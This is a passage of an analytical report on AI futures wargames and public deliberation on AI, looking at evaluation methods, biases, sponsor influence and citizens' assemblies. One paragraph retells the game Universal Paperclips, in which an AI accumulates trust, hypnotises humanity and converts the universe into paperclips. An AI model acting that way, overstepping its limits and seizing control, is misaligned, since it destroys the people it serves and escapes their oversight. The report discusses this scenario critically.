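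*"GenAI Defaults to Bias!" Gamify AI Literacy Through Reflections on Prompts* (2025) describes a party game that ten groups of three, mostly friends, played for six seven-minute rounds. Before and after the game, each player answered seven open questions, such as how generative AI represents social and cultural elements in images. The researchers sorted the answers into accurate understanding, flawed understanding and no understanding. This is better than asking players whether they learned anything, because players can be confident and wrong. However, every group played the game, so there was no comparison group to show how much people improve just by thinking about the same questions twice. The researchers present their evidence of learning as preliminary.

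There is less evidence on megagames. RAi UK's *Gaming Ethics Across Borders* describes one that researchers ran in Britain and Australia during a project from January to March 2026. Students, researchers and practitioners dealt with misinformation, conflicts over fairness and recommendations from AI systems. They consistently reported that the game helped them think more critically about trust, accountability and human oversight. RAi UK says the team collected quantitative data in both countries, but doesn't give the number of players or any test results. The organisers could use the game to test players' skill by making some of the AI's recommendations wrong and counting how often players followed them. HvA, the university that ran the Amsterdam megagame described earlier, published its account before holding its planned interviews with players.

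The climate game World Climate has been studied on a much larger scale. Players act as delegates to the UN climate negotiations and pledge to cut emissions. The organisers enter the pledges into a climate model, which immediately shows the expected warming, and the delegates negotiate again. In 2018, Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues published survey results from more than 2,000 participants in 39 sessions across eight countries. After playing, participants knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and were keener to learn and act. The gains were just as strong among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets.

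In the World Climate study, people whose sense of urgency grew also tended to become more willing to act, but gains in knowledge were not linked to greater willingness. So a game may motivate people mainly through feeling. This is less worrying in World Climate, where the feedback comes from a tested climate model, than in an AI game, where it comes from a facilitator's judgement or dice rolls set up by the designer. The climate study also had no control group and measured intentions rather than actions.

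The lack of a control group matters because something much shorter than a game can also shift opinions about AI. In a pilot experiment by Noah C. Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about those risks and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. They were rating their own change and may have sensed which answer the experimenter hoped for, as may players who fill in a form in front of their facilitator. A four-hour game needs to have more effect than a short text, and a survey of players alone can't show whether it does.

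### Why a vivid future seems likelier

Acting out an invasion of Taiwan gives players no new information about how likely a real one is, but it can still raise their estimate. People tend to judge an event as more likely when they can easily bring it to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. In an experiment that John Carroll published in 1978, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning.

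Detail adds to the effect. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although an invasion and a break together cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. An AI game produces a long chain of such events, such as a theft that leads to a treaty, then a betrayal, then a war. Each step makes the next easier to believe, even though every added step makes the whole sequence less likely.

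Imagining a future that is hard to picture may make it seem less likely. In a 1985 study by Steven Sherman and colleagues, imagining an invented disease made students think they were more likely to catch it if its symptoms were easy to picture, such as muscle aches, but less likely if they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A future in which companies adopt AI gradually over thirty years is hard to stage in an afternoon. Players may therefore leave thinking it less likely than they did before, even though nothing in the game was evidence against it.

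Imagining can change behaviour too. In a 1982 study, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter had some householders listen to a description of cable television's benefits and others imagine enjoying them. About 20% of the listeners later subscribed, compared with 47% of those who imagined the benefits. So if officials act differently after an AI game, that doesn't by itself show that they understand AI better.

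Designers can reasonably reply that people often start with the opposite error, giving such events too low a probability. Avin and colleagues cite H. A. DeWeerd, who found in 1974 that readers tended to reject predictions that differed from their own but readily accepted the same kinds of events once they had happened. A vivid game might bring such a reader's estimate closer to the truth. Early games of Intelligence Rising may have done this, because AI has advanced faster than their designers expected. But researchers can't tell from a rise in belief on a survey whether the game corrected an error or created one.

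The debrief could reduce the risk that players become too attached to the outcome they played out. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman showed in 1995 that people became less attached to an outcome they had explained if they then explained a plausible alternative. The facilitators of the early games warned players that the pace was deliberately fast, but the players had experienced only the fast version. Asking each team to explain how the same opening could have led to an uneventful ending would probably help more than a warning.

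### How to run a better evaluation

Organisers could randomly assign half of the people who sign up to play first. The other half would read the same background material, discuss it for the same length of time and play a few months later. Everyone would get to play, and both groups would be equally interested in AI at the start. If concern rose by 20 points among players and 15 among readers, the game would account for only five of those 20 points.

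Both groups would answer the same questions before the first group's session, just after it, and about six months later, before the second group played. The last survey matters most because excitement fades. It should also ask about specific actions respondents have taken, such as changing a plan or commissioning an audit, and the organisers should check a sample of the answers against documents. They would need to follow up with people who didn't reply, since enthusiasts are more likely to fill in a form six months after a game.

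To test skill, the organisers could give everyone an unfamiliar draft treaty with a gap like the one in the Singapore Agreement. Markers who didn't know who had played would count how many people found the gap.

Calibration needs forecasts about events in the next few months, because nobody can yet score a forecast about 2035. One common measure is the Brier score, which for each forecast is

(*p* − *o*)²

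where *p* is the probability the person gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a player forecasts many possible AI incidents, of which 30% happen. Before the game, the player gives each one a 20% chance, and afterwards 60%. The average scores are

before: 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.22

after: 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30

The player was right to raise the estimates but raised them so far that the forecasts became less accurate. In a survey that recorded only the direction of the change, this would have looked like a success.

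The main obstacle is sample size. A study needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference between players and readers (0.3 standard deviations). But people in the same session influence one another. If that produces a correlation of 0.1 between their answers, and ten people attend each session, the study needs about 330 people in each group, or 33 games and 33 reading sessions. The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied were played over nearly four years. Several organisations could reach the total much sooner by using one questionnaire and pooling the answers, as long as they recorded which game each person played.

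## When does a game become advocacy?

Even a good evaluation can show only that a game changed players' minds, not whether they worked out the new belief themselves or absorbed it from the rules. In *Persuasive Games* (2007), the game designer and scholar Ian Bogost called this kind of influence procedural rhetoric, which he defined as "the art of persuasion through rule-based representations and interactions" (quoted in King, *Procedural Rhetorics*). A designer makes some actions work and others fail, and players form an opinion by trying them. Bogost was writing about videogames, but Klabbers points out that the definition also covers board and card games.

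Frank Lantz's browser game Universal Paperclips (2017) is a simple example. The player is an AI that makes paperclips, at first one per click. As its human owners come to trust it, they allow it more computing power. Later the AI can cure cancer, but the main reward for doing so is more trust. Eventually it releases drones that hypnotise humanity, then turns the Earth and the rest of the universe into paperclips. The player destroys everything because the game counts paperclips, and so experiences, without a lecture on AI safety, how a capable AI with a harmless-sounding goal could do terrible things.

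The game presents this argument very well but doesn't test it. Lantz chose the AI's goal, so playing the game can't show whether a real paperclip-making AI would stop. Players come away understanding the worry, but whether it is justified depends on how real AI systems acquire their goals.

### What the makers of AI games say they want

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give Intelligence Rising two purposes: to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. These purposes can conflict, because raising awareness of the risks assumes they are serious, and exploration should be open to finding that they are small. CSER lists three functions for the game. Two of them, making the risks feel plausible and teaching lessons from research on AI governance, pass on what the designers already think. The third is to study how players think about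 the competition to build AI.

Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, has neutral official aims. According to the Charity Commission's *Governing document Technology Strategy Roleplay*, it exists to educate the public, and decision-makers in particular, about the impact and governance of transformative technologies. The trustees are more pointed in the charity's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024), saying that its workshops "underscore risks" that could be catastrophic if AI is not governed carefully.

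Most of the charity's early money came from donors. In the 18 months to April 2024 it took in about £232,000, less than 4% of it from clients' fees. Three philanthropic organisations gave around £150,000 specifically for a documentary based on the charity's approach. An individual gave £50,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on reducing catastrophic risks, also contributed. Income for the following year was about £306,500, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history Technology Strategy Roleplay*.

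A client who pays for an afternoon's training mainly wants a useful session, while a donor who wants to reduce AI risk also wants players to take that risk seriously. There is no sign that donors influenced the rules, most of which were written before the charity existed. The designers' beliefs probably matter more, since several designers were already working on AI risk when they built the game.

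The documentary *Intelligence Rising* is probably the film those donors paid for. Its makers have since appealed for money to run more wargames. In *We can make AI's hardest decisions feel real*, they describe the film as a rehearsal and "not a warning about AI", but they also call the path AI takes the most urgent question of our time.

The AI Futures Project describes its exercise as a way to simulate the development of AGI, and says it has helped inform the thinking of the group and many participants. That is a research aim, but the group also makes policy recommendations, and one of its researchers, Thomas Larsen, previously founded an AI safety advocacy organisation. The same run can easily serve as both research and advocacy, since the organisers can learn from a congressional aide's decisions while the aide comes to worry about AI.

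### Do the rules decide the moral?

Suppose the rules of a game make every race to build AI end in catastrophe. A group races, everyone loses, and in the debrief a player says they now realise how dangerous racing is. The player has only learned a rule that the designers wrote because they already believed racing was dangerous. But the lesson may feel like the player's own discovery, which could make it more convincing than a lecture.

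The published rules of Intelligence Rising don't go that far. In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the players' slides, a team that safely develops the most advanced AI wins even if it raced to get there. China won this way in the game recounted earlier, after attacking California. But under the rules, an unsafe system always means that everybody loses. A player who thinks an unsafe system would cause serious but repairable damage can't act on that opinion in the game.

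The game's makers state their aim of raising awareness in the journal article and the charity's documents, but not always where players will see it. The slides describe the game as a "sandbox" for exploring futures, with dynamics "representative of the future of AI tech development". A player who saw only the slides would expect an open-ended exploration based on a realistic model. Stating the aim on the first slide would fix this.

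Players can also contest the facilitator's rulings in the debrief, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues added one rule because a player asked for it. But they treat some of the players' objections as misconceptions. Some probably are, and the designers sometimes accept that a player may be right, as they did over whether one company could "capture the future". Still, the designers wrote the rules and also decide which objections count as mistakes.

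The weakest reply to the charge of advocacy is that games can end well. In Intelligence Rising, good endings have tended to follow coordination or a pause, which many people in AI safety recommend. A game designed purely to persuade would also need such endings, to show players what they should have done. How often teams raced and things still turned out fine would be more informative, but neither Gruetzemacher and colleagues nor the AI Futures Project has published that number.

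One player's account shows how a premise can pass from game to game. After playing Intelligence Rising with members of several effective altruism groups, the player wrote a home-made version, *AGI development role playing game*. It has four teams and five rounds of three years each, and the organisers give each team secret goals and weaknesses that should resemble real life. Players should already understand "the risks of AGI", so the game starts from the premise that those risks are real. The player may have believed this before playing Intelligence Rising, so the account isn't evidence that Intelligence Rising converts people. But anyone who joins the new game will meet the same premise again, and may take it as confirmation.

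The warnings may still be right. An argument made through rules can be sound, just as an essay can. But a player usually has to accept a doubtful rule to keep playing, whereas a reader can reject a doubtful sentence.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Military sponsors have interests too. In July and August 2002, the US Joint Forces Command ran an exercise to assess "rapid decisive operations", a way of fighting it had been developing. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes a mix of live forces and computer simulations, with more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations. The exercise cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged war game exposed US vulnerability low tech warfare* (2024).

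In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force called Blue faced a country on the Gulf called Red. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red's forces in the south. The head of the command, General William Kernan, had promised reporters "free play" in which Red could win, a promise quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008).

Blue moved its fleet into the Gulf and issued an ultimatum, so Van Riper struck first. His own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), describes what followed. A retired naval officer who assessed the attack judged that Blue's losses included major warships and four amphibious ships. The controllers worked backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to carry on, and ruled that it had lost only four ships, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. The officer then learned that the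 simulation had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. Removing every hit by those missiles reduced the losses by one ship.

From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's chief of staff. Controllers had Red switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could attack them. Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four islands, so controllers scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue also couldn't find the general Van Riper was playing, so they scripted his location until Blue killed the character, as planned, on 9 August.

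Van Riper complained to Army Times that the exercise had become scripted. In October 2002, the U.S. Naval Institute's *World naval developments war game raises questions* treated this as disputed. But according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command's own review acknowledged that the controllers had constrained Red's free play to give Blue a win. Van Riper was not neutral, since the controllers had undone much of his success, but he quoted their messages and rated each restriction separately, calling several minor. He also suggested three possible reasons for the islands' surrender, including that the designers had made Red too strong from the start.

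Some restrictions had practical causes, since live landings had to go ahead on schedule and there weren't enough staff to run a full battle at night. A scripted exercise can give troops useful practice, but it is very poor evidence that a way of fighting works. The command nevertheless described this one in its final report as its most extensive and realistic assessment so far. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) reports that people who teach wargaming have since used it as a "poster child" for how not to run a game. Anderson had served on the Red team.

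The command had an interest in showing that its concept worked, while an AI safety organisation has an interest in showing that the danger is real. Either can get the result it wants through adjudication. A facilitator who expects catastrophe might, without noticing the bias, give poor odds to a plan that would remove the danger in the second turn. Intelligence Rising does better in one respect, because its designers set their main premises before play and published some of them, whereas the controllers in 2002 promised free play and then changed course midway.

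The 2002 exercise also had a senior officer on the losing side who kept records and was willing to complain, but his report did not become public until 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked the government to release it. Few people who play an AI game for an afternoon could write a comparable report.

### A movement tests its own tactics

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a wargame about AGI and animal welfare. Sentient Futures, which wants the future to go well for all sentient beings, organised the game to find out whether the movement's strategies would survive rapid AI progress and international tension. It first ran the AI Futures Project's exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then adapted it. Players took roles close to their own expertise, as governments, AI companies, meat producers, advocates or funders, and played four rounds in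 three hours.

The story began in January 2029, as China was introducing Golden Wing, an AI system for running caged-chicken farms, at home and in parts of Africa. Advocates launched massive campaigns against it in Africa, but few consumers were swayed because the chicken was cheap and plentiful. The United States banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming and briefly succeeded, but once AGI arrived, the company no longer needed them and the government ordered it to fire them. As war approached, governments cared about food supplies and paid little attention to animal welfare.

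A few things did work. Early contacts with sympathetic staff at AI companies brought in hundreds of millions of dollars, and a coalition of advocacy groups became essential when major funders withdrew support from some of them. But one player said the animal organisations had been "woefully underprepared", and another said normal campaigning had lost all its power.

The movement deserves credit for publishing such a discouraging result, but the game is weak evidence that the tactics would fail in reality. A campaign that needs years to change public opinion can't do much in a three-hour game. The players representing advocates hadn't prepared a strategy, so the game tested their improvisation more than the movement's best plan. Sentient Futures also kept the race between the United States and China from the AI Futures exercise. Both runs of the animal version ended with the two countries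 close to war and animals forgotten, and the organisers say they would require more actions about animals next time.

The result was also less awkward for Sentient Futures than for the leaders who played. The group wants people to plan for animals' future under advanced AI, and the failure of older tactics is a reason to do so. Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation that runs conventional campaigns, paid the hosting costs and had more reason to be uncomfortable. When judging whether a result counts against a sponsor's interests, it helps to consider each sponsor separately.

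### Telling inquiry from persuasion

Nobody outside a game can see its designers' motives, but some signs are easier to check.

| Sign of inquiry | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise | Millennium Challenge 2002 | Animal welfare game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Some | None | None at the time, and controllers changed them during play | Organisers share their materials |
| Stated assumptions | In papers and debriefs | In the AI 2027 scenario | Free play promised, then withdrawn | Scenario and limitations published |
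| Results that could embarrass the sponsor | Races that end well, but no count published | Races that end well, but no count published | Red's first strike, which controllers scaled down | Usual tactics failed |
| Outside facilitators | Mostly the designers, who are training others | The organisers or local groups | The command itself | The organisers, with help from AI Futures staff |

Published rules are the most useful sign, because a sponsor could state its assumptions honestly and still leave out the one that matters most.

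Before a series of games, organisers could also write down which result would count against their view. For Intelligence Rising, such a result might be safe endings in most of the games where teams raced without an agreement. Organisers would also have to publish the odds of the final safety roll, because generous odds would produce many safe endings however recklessly people played.

An outside facilitator should ideally disagree with the sponsor. A researcher who considers AI catastrophe very unlikely could run five games with the usual cards, and the regular facilitators could run another five. If only the regular facilitators' games ended in disaster, their rulings would be the first thing to examine. Inviting a sceptic as a player isn't enough. Van Riper planned Red's first strike, but the controllers limited what he could attempt and decided how many ships the strike sank.

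## What do public workshops on AI futures find, and how far does the framing decide it?

Participants in public workshops speak for themselves, and there are no dice, victory conditions or adversary. Organisers still influence the outcome by choosing the question, the background material, the experts and the range of possible answers. In the best-documented cases, members of the public accepted AI on conditions, such as human oversight and tighter limits where mistakes have serious consequences. But several of those events assumed that the AI would exist, so they are better evidence of what conditions people want than of whether they want the technology at all.

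### Four ways of asking

Robert Jungk and Norbert Müllert developed the future workshop from the 1960s onwards so that ordinary people could help shape technology instead of just adapting to it. A moderator leads the group through three phases. In the critique phase, participants list everything that bothers them about the present. In the imagination phase, they ignore practical limits and invent the future they would like. In the implementation phase, they work out which parts of that future they could bring about, and how. According to the University of Cologne's guide to the method, *Zukunftswerkstatt*, every participant counts as an expert, and imagination matters as much as existing knowledge.

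The order of the phases also frames the discussion. HIIG's *Criticise your utopia* (2022), a manual from an internet research institute in Berlin, has groups begin with their own worries about digital life. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop that drew on the same tradition but opened with desirable futures ten years ahead and the role of AI in them. A group that starts with complaints can easily conclude that something should not exist. That conclusion is harder to voice when the first task is to find a place for AI in a good future, though a participant could still describe a future with very little AI.

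Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center in the United States devised the citizens' jury in 1971. A small group, chosen to resemble the population, spends several days hearing and questioning expert witnesses. The jurors then vote or write recommendations. A citizens' assembly is usually a larger version of this.

A public dialogue has a looser format. Organisers recruit a varied group, often with extra places for communities that the technology is likely to affect, and the group meets specialists over several sessions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, has mixed dialogue and jury methods. Its 50-person Citizens' Biometrics Council met in 2020 to discuss what is and isn't acceptable in technologies such as facial recognition. Members called for stronger laws and an independent body to oversee the technology.

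The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the steps. Organisers survey a random, representative sample, give the participants balanced reading material, and put them in small groups to discuss it. The participants question experts who disagree with each other, then answer the survey again.

| Form | Who takes part | How they learn about the subject | What the organisers record |
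|---|---|---|---|
| Future workshop | Usually people with a stake in the problem | Mostly from each other | Complaints, ideas and plans in the group's own words |
| Citizens' jury or assembly | A few dozen people or more, chosen to resemble the population | Expert witnesses, over several days | Votes, reasons and recommendations |
| Public dialogue | A varied group, often including affected communities | Scenarios, films or prototypes, and talks with specialists | The researchers' summary of the main themes |
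| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often of hundreds | A briefing document and a panel of experts | Answers to the same survey before and after |

A poll makes change easy to measure, but participants can only choose among answers the organisers wrote. In a future workshop, people can say whatever they like, but it is hard to tell how many others would agree.

### Forty citizens in Lausanne

In November 2025 EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the recruitment in unusual detail. Letters went to 7,000 random addresses supplied by the national statistics office, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery selected 40 of them. The lottery corrected some imbalances, such as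 the volunteers' higher level of education, but it could not bring in people who had ignored the letter because AI seemed too technical.

On the first day, members heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center and met two members of parliament. On the second day, they heard more experts and grouped their concerns into eight clusters, which they narrowed to five on the third day. On the last day, they drafted proposals, voted where they disagreed, and watched the final wording being written on a large screen.

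The organisers count 20 proposals. In the preamble, members summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master". They wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI providers, a label for work made by humans, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also asked for more money for sports clubs, theatre and scouts, so that people would keep meeting in person.

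In one proposal, members called for lasting public funding of AI research and named EPFL first among their examples. EPFL had hosted the event, co-funded it with a foundation, and supplied the main speaker, whose introduction covered the resources AI needs and Swiss AI projects. The host may well have influenced the proposal, but members might have recommended public research whoever was hosting. In the questionnaire, completed before the talks, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies.

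It may be more revealing that no proposal deals directly with losing control of AI, although the preamble asks for limits on its freedom to make decisions. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The organisers' outline of the first day's talks lists data security, digital sovereignty and regulation, but not this risk. A speaker on the subject might have prompted a proposal, or members may have found jobs and cybercrime more urgent.

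Members reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start. They also rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but this measures only how fair the speakers seemed, because people new to a subject have little way of noticing what speakers leave out.

The EPFL AI Center published the proposals in February 2026 as a basis for further discussion. The center cannot create a federal office or impose taxes, so the results depend on politicians taking up the proposals. Governments can act more directly, and some are showing interest. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent assembly in the UK.

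According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, the organisers of Taiwan's government-commissioned assemblies on AI planned to open with an "Immersive Skit" to align participants with the assembly's goals "both logically and emotionally". A skit can help people who would struggle with a briefing paper, but it also sets a mood before discussion begins. A comedy about a clumsy chatbot would set a different mood from a drama about a wrongful arrest.

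### A forum with six companies

Also in November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an online deliberative poll on AI agents, which plan and act for their users. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* lists 503 participants from the United States and India and six collaborating companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing material for balance, and some of them answered participants' questions.

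Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that ask about a user's cultural norms over agents that guess.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that two questions guided the event: how people should use agents, and where users find them most valuable. Someone who thinks companies should not release agents at all has no obvious way to answer either question. Participants could reject particular uses, and their caution about medicine and money shows that they were willing to. But an event built around these questions was likely to find support for agents, provided there were safeguards.

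The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that advised the forum and helped check its materials, makes a reasonable case for asking only how agents should be limited. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* points out that "deployment is happening right now" while people debate whether agents should have autonomy. If agents are coming anyway, advice about limits is more useful to a company than a verdict on whether agents should exist. Even so, the answers should not be read as public approval of agents.

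The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, in which about 1,000 people from around 70 countries answer questions through an AI-assisted interface. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in the round on agents, nearly half said AI should face stricter rules than ordinary apps. Most placed the main responsibility on the companies that build AI. These answers are somewhat tougher on the industry than the forum's main findings, but the two events asked different questions, so the contrast may come from the wording.

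Both organisations use AI to help run the discussions. People are less willing to join a discussion led by an AI facilitator than one led by a human, and the gap is wider among those who think AI is risky. An AI-run workshop about AI may therefore attract fewer sceptics.

The companies welcomed the results but announced no specific product changes. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of areas the company was already focusing on. Stanford planned a second forum in 2026 with more companies. A company could show that the exercise matters by naming a feature it delayed or redesigned because of what participants said.

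### The same jurors, different answers

An older British case shows how much an answer can depend on the setting. In February 2019, two citizens' juries considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and a health research centre in Manchester commissioned the juries. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the methods and votes.

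The organisers advertised mainly on a job website and received 451 applications. They chose 18 jurors for Manchester and 18 for Coventry to match the English population and its existing opinions on automated decisions. Jurors received £500 for five days. One expert argued for accuracy and another for explanations, while others covered the law and the technical trade-off between the two. Jurors then chose between three imaginary systems. System A was 75% accurate and fully explained its decisions, B was 85% accurate with a partial explanation, and C was 95% accurate with no explanation.

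| Setting | Voted for A | Voted for B | Voted for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Matching donor kidneys | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 42% | 36% | 22% |

The jurors had sensible reasons for answering differently. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time or to challenge a biased decision, while a patient having a stroke mainly needs the right treatment quickly. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up.

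But the scenarios also differed in their witnesses, as van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge. Those in the medical scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who had had strokes. The witnesses in the other two were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the system rather than be subject to its decisions, and no rejected applicant or former offender spoke. Other evidence suggests that the choice of witnesses doesn't fully explain the results. Nesta also found support for AI in healthcare and opposition to it in criminal justice. Juries run by the RSA, a British charity, wanted human oversight of AI in policing, while a central concern in healthcare was empathy.

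The accuracy figures also had a large influence. Out of 1,000 stroke diagnoses, system C would get 50 wrong and system A would get 250 wrong, so choosing A for its full explanation meant 200 more mistakes. If A had been 93% accurate, the difference would have been 20. The organisers chose the percentages to give jurors clear choices, not to match real systems. The votes show that these jurors would not give up that much accuracy for an explanation, but many still valued one. For kidney matching, 13 of the 36 said an explanation was at least fairly important, but only three voted for a system that gave any.

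Jurors also had to choose an AI system. They had no fourth option of leaving the decision to a doctor or police officer. That option would have matched B on accuracy, since the organisers described B as being as accurate as a human expert, and it could have offered a fuller explanation. One juror doubted that AI could judge whether someone would reoffend, but could not record that view on the ballot.

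The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) acknowledges that some experts consider the trade-off between accuracy and explanation a false dichotomy, because there are ways to explain very accurate systems. It also acknowledges that the juries may have overemphasised accuracy and that the questions encouraged jurors to think of the majority who receive a correct decision. When the ICO showed the results to people from industry, some asked whether jurors would have cared so little about explanations if they had imagined being misdiagnosed.

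The two juries also give a rough measure of how much groups differ when the framing stays the same. They had the same materials and facilitators, and voted similarly in three of the settings. On recruitment, though, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B, while Manchester's jurors split evenly, six for each system. If jurors had voted independently, a gap at least that large in support for B would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But they had spent days talking to each other, so one persuasive juror could have moved several votes. Two workshops with different framings would therefore probably differ somewhat in this way even if the framing had no effect.

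This sponsor did use the results. In their guidance on explaining AI decisions, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, tell organisations to consider the context. This advice follows from the jurors' clearest message, which depends less on the exact accuracy figures.

### When people can say stop

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors. The organisers surveyed participants before they received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. In the end 59.5% chose to resume, and the government did so. A smaller majority wanted the country to use less nuclear power overall.

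People supported finishing the reactors even though they could have chosen "stop", which made their support more convincing. AI companies could easily gain the same credibility by also asking participants in a forum on agents whether companies should release agents that can spend a user's money at all.

### A poll that measured the change

Researchers in Norway let people oppose AI outright and included a control group. In June and September 2022, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, 2024) asked people how strongly they opposed or supported three possible uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and whom to release on parole. Answers ran from 1 (very strong opposition) to 7 (very strong support).

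Their supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives the averages for 118 people who deliberated and 89 who did not. Support for using AI in parole decisions rose from 3.58 to 4.49 among those who deliberated, which took the group from mild opposition to mild support. In the control group it slipped from 3.49 to 3.42. Subtracting the control group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as news about AI:

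(4.487 − 3.583) − (3.424 − 3.494) ≈ 0.97

The researchers' own estimates of the shift range from 0.85 to 1.00 points for the three uses. That is roughly 0.6 to 0.75 standard deviations of people's answers beforehand, which is large for a short event.

The control group rules out the news as the cause of the rise, but the comparison cannot show whether participants learned something or were persuaded. They read the material, talked in groups and heard experts, while the control group did none of this, so a slanted leaflet could have produced the same rise as a fair one. To tell learning from persuasion, the researchers would have needed a second group that deliberated with different material.

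Members of the Swiss assembly also became more favourable to AI, and Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that deliberative polls can make people more optimistic about it. Their abstract builds on a forum about chatbots that Stanford held with Meta in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. But in Noah C. Wilson's pilot experiment, described earlier, a few minutes with material about catastrophic risks left most people more concerned and keener on regulation. Which way opinion moves probably depends on what people learn. Universities and companies that work with AI are likely to explain its uses, while campaigners are likely to explain how it could go wrong.

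### Has anyone varied the framing itself?

No published experiment appears to have varied the scenarios, experts or questions across otherwise identical AI workshops and compared the conclusions. Evidence from related subjects suggests that some kinds of framing matter much more than others.

Prompts may be among the weaker influences on participants' views. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compares people who reflected with an AI's guidance before a group discussion, people who did a fixed version of the exercise, and a control group. After the discussion, the groups differed by only about 0.01 standard deviations in how extreme their opinions were, and by at most 0.07 in how certain they were. The fixed version did lower people's ratings of how well they understood the policy, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group.

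This result is reassuring about neutral prompts, but it doesn't rule out an effect from facilitators who steer, because the exercise asked people to reflect without pushing them towards an answer. Extremity is also a poor measure of steering, because a group that moved from mild opposition to equally mild support would have changed its mind without becoming more extreme.

Background reading can have a stronger effect, even when it is balanced. In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues reported an experiment in which Americans read about the risks and benefits of nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. Afterwards, people with different cultural values disagreed more than similar people who had read nothing, because each side found support for its existing outlook. The participants who read did so alone, though, and a discussion might have narrowed the gap.

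In an experiment published in 2003, James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested how discussion changes the effect of framing. Participants read an article that presented limits on political donations either as a threat to free speech or as a way to curb special interests, and the article influenced their opinions. That influence disappeared when they talked with people who had read the other article, but not when they talked with people who had read the same one.

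That result is awkward for AI workshops, because everyone at them usually reads the same briefing. Even a mixed group, whose members can correct one another's prejudices, cannot correct an omission they all share. Organisers could give half the people at each table a briefing written by an AI company and the other half one written by its critics, and let them compare the two.

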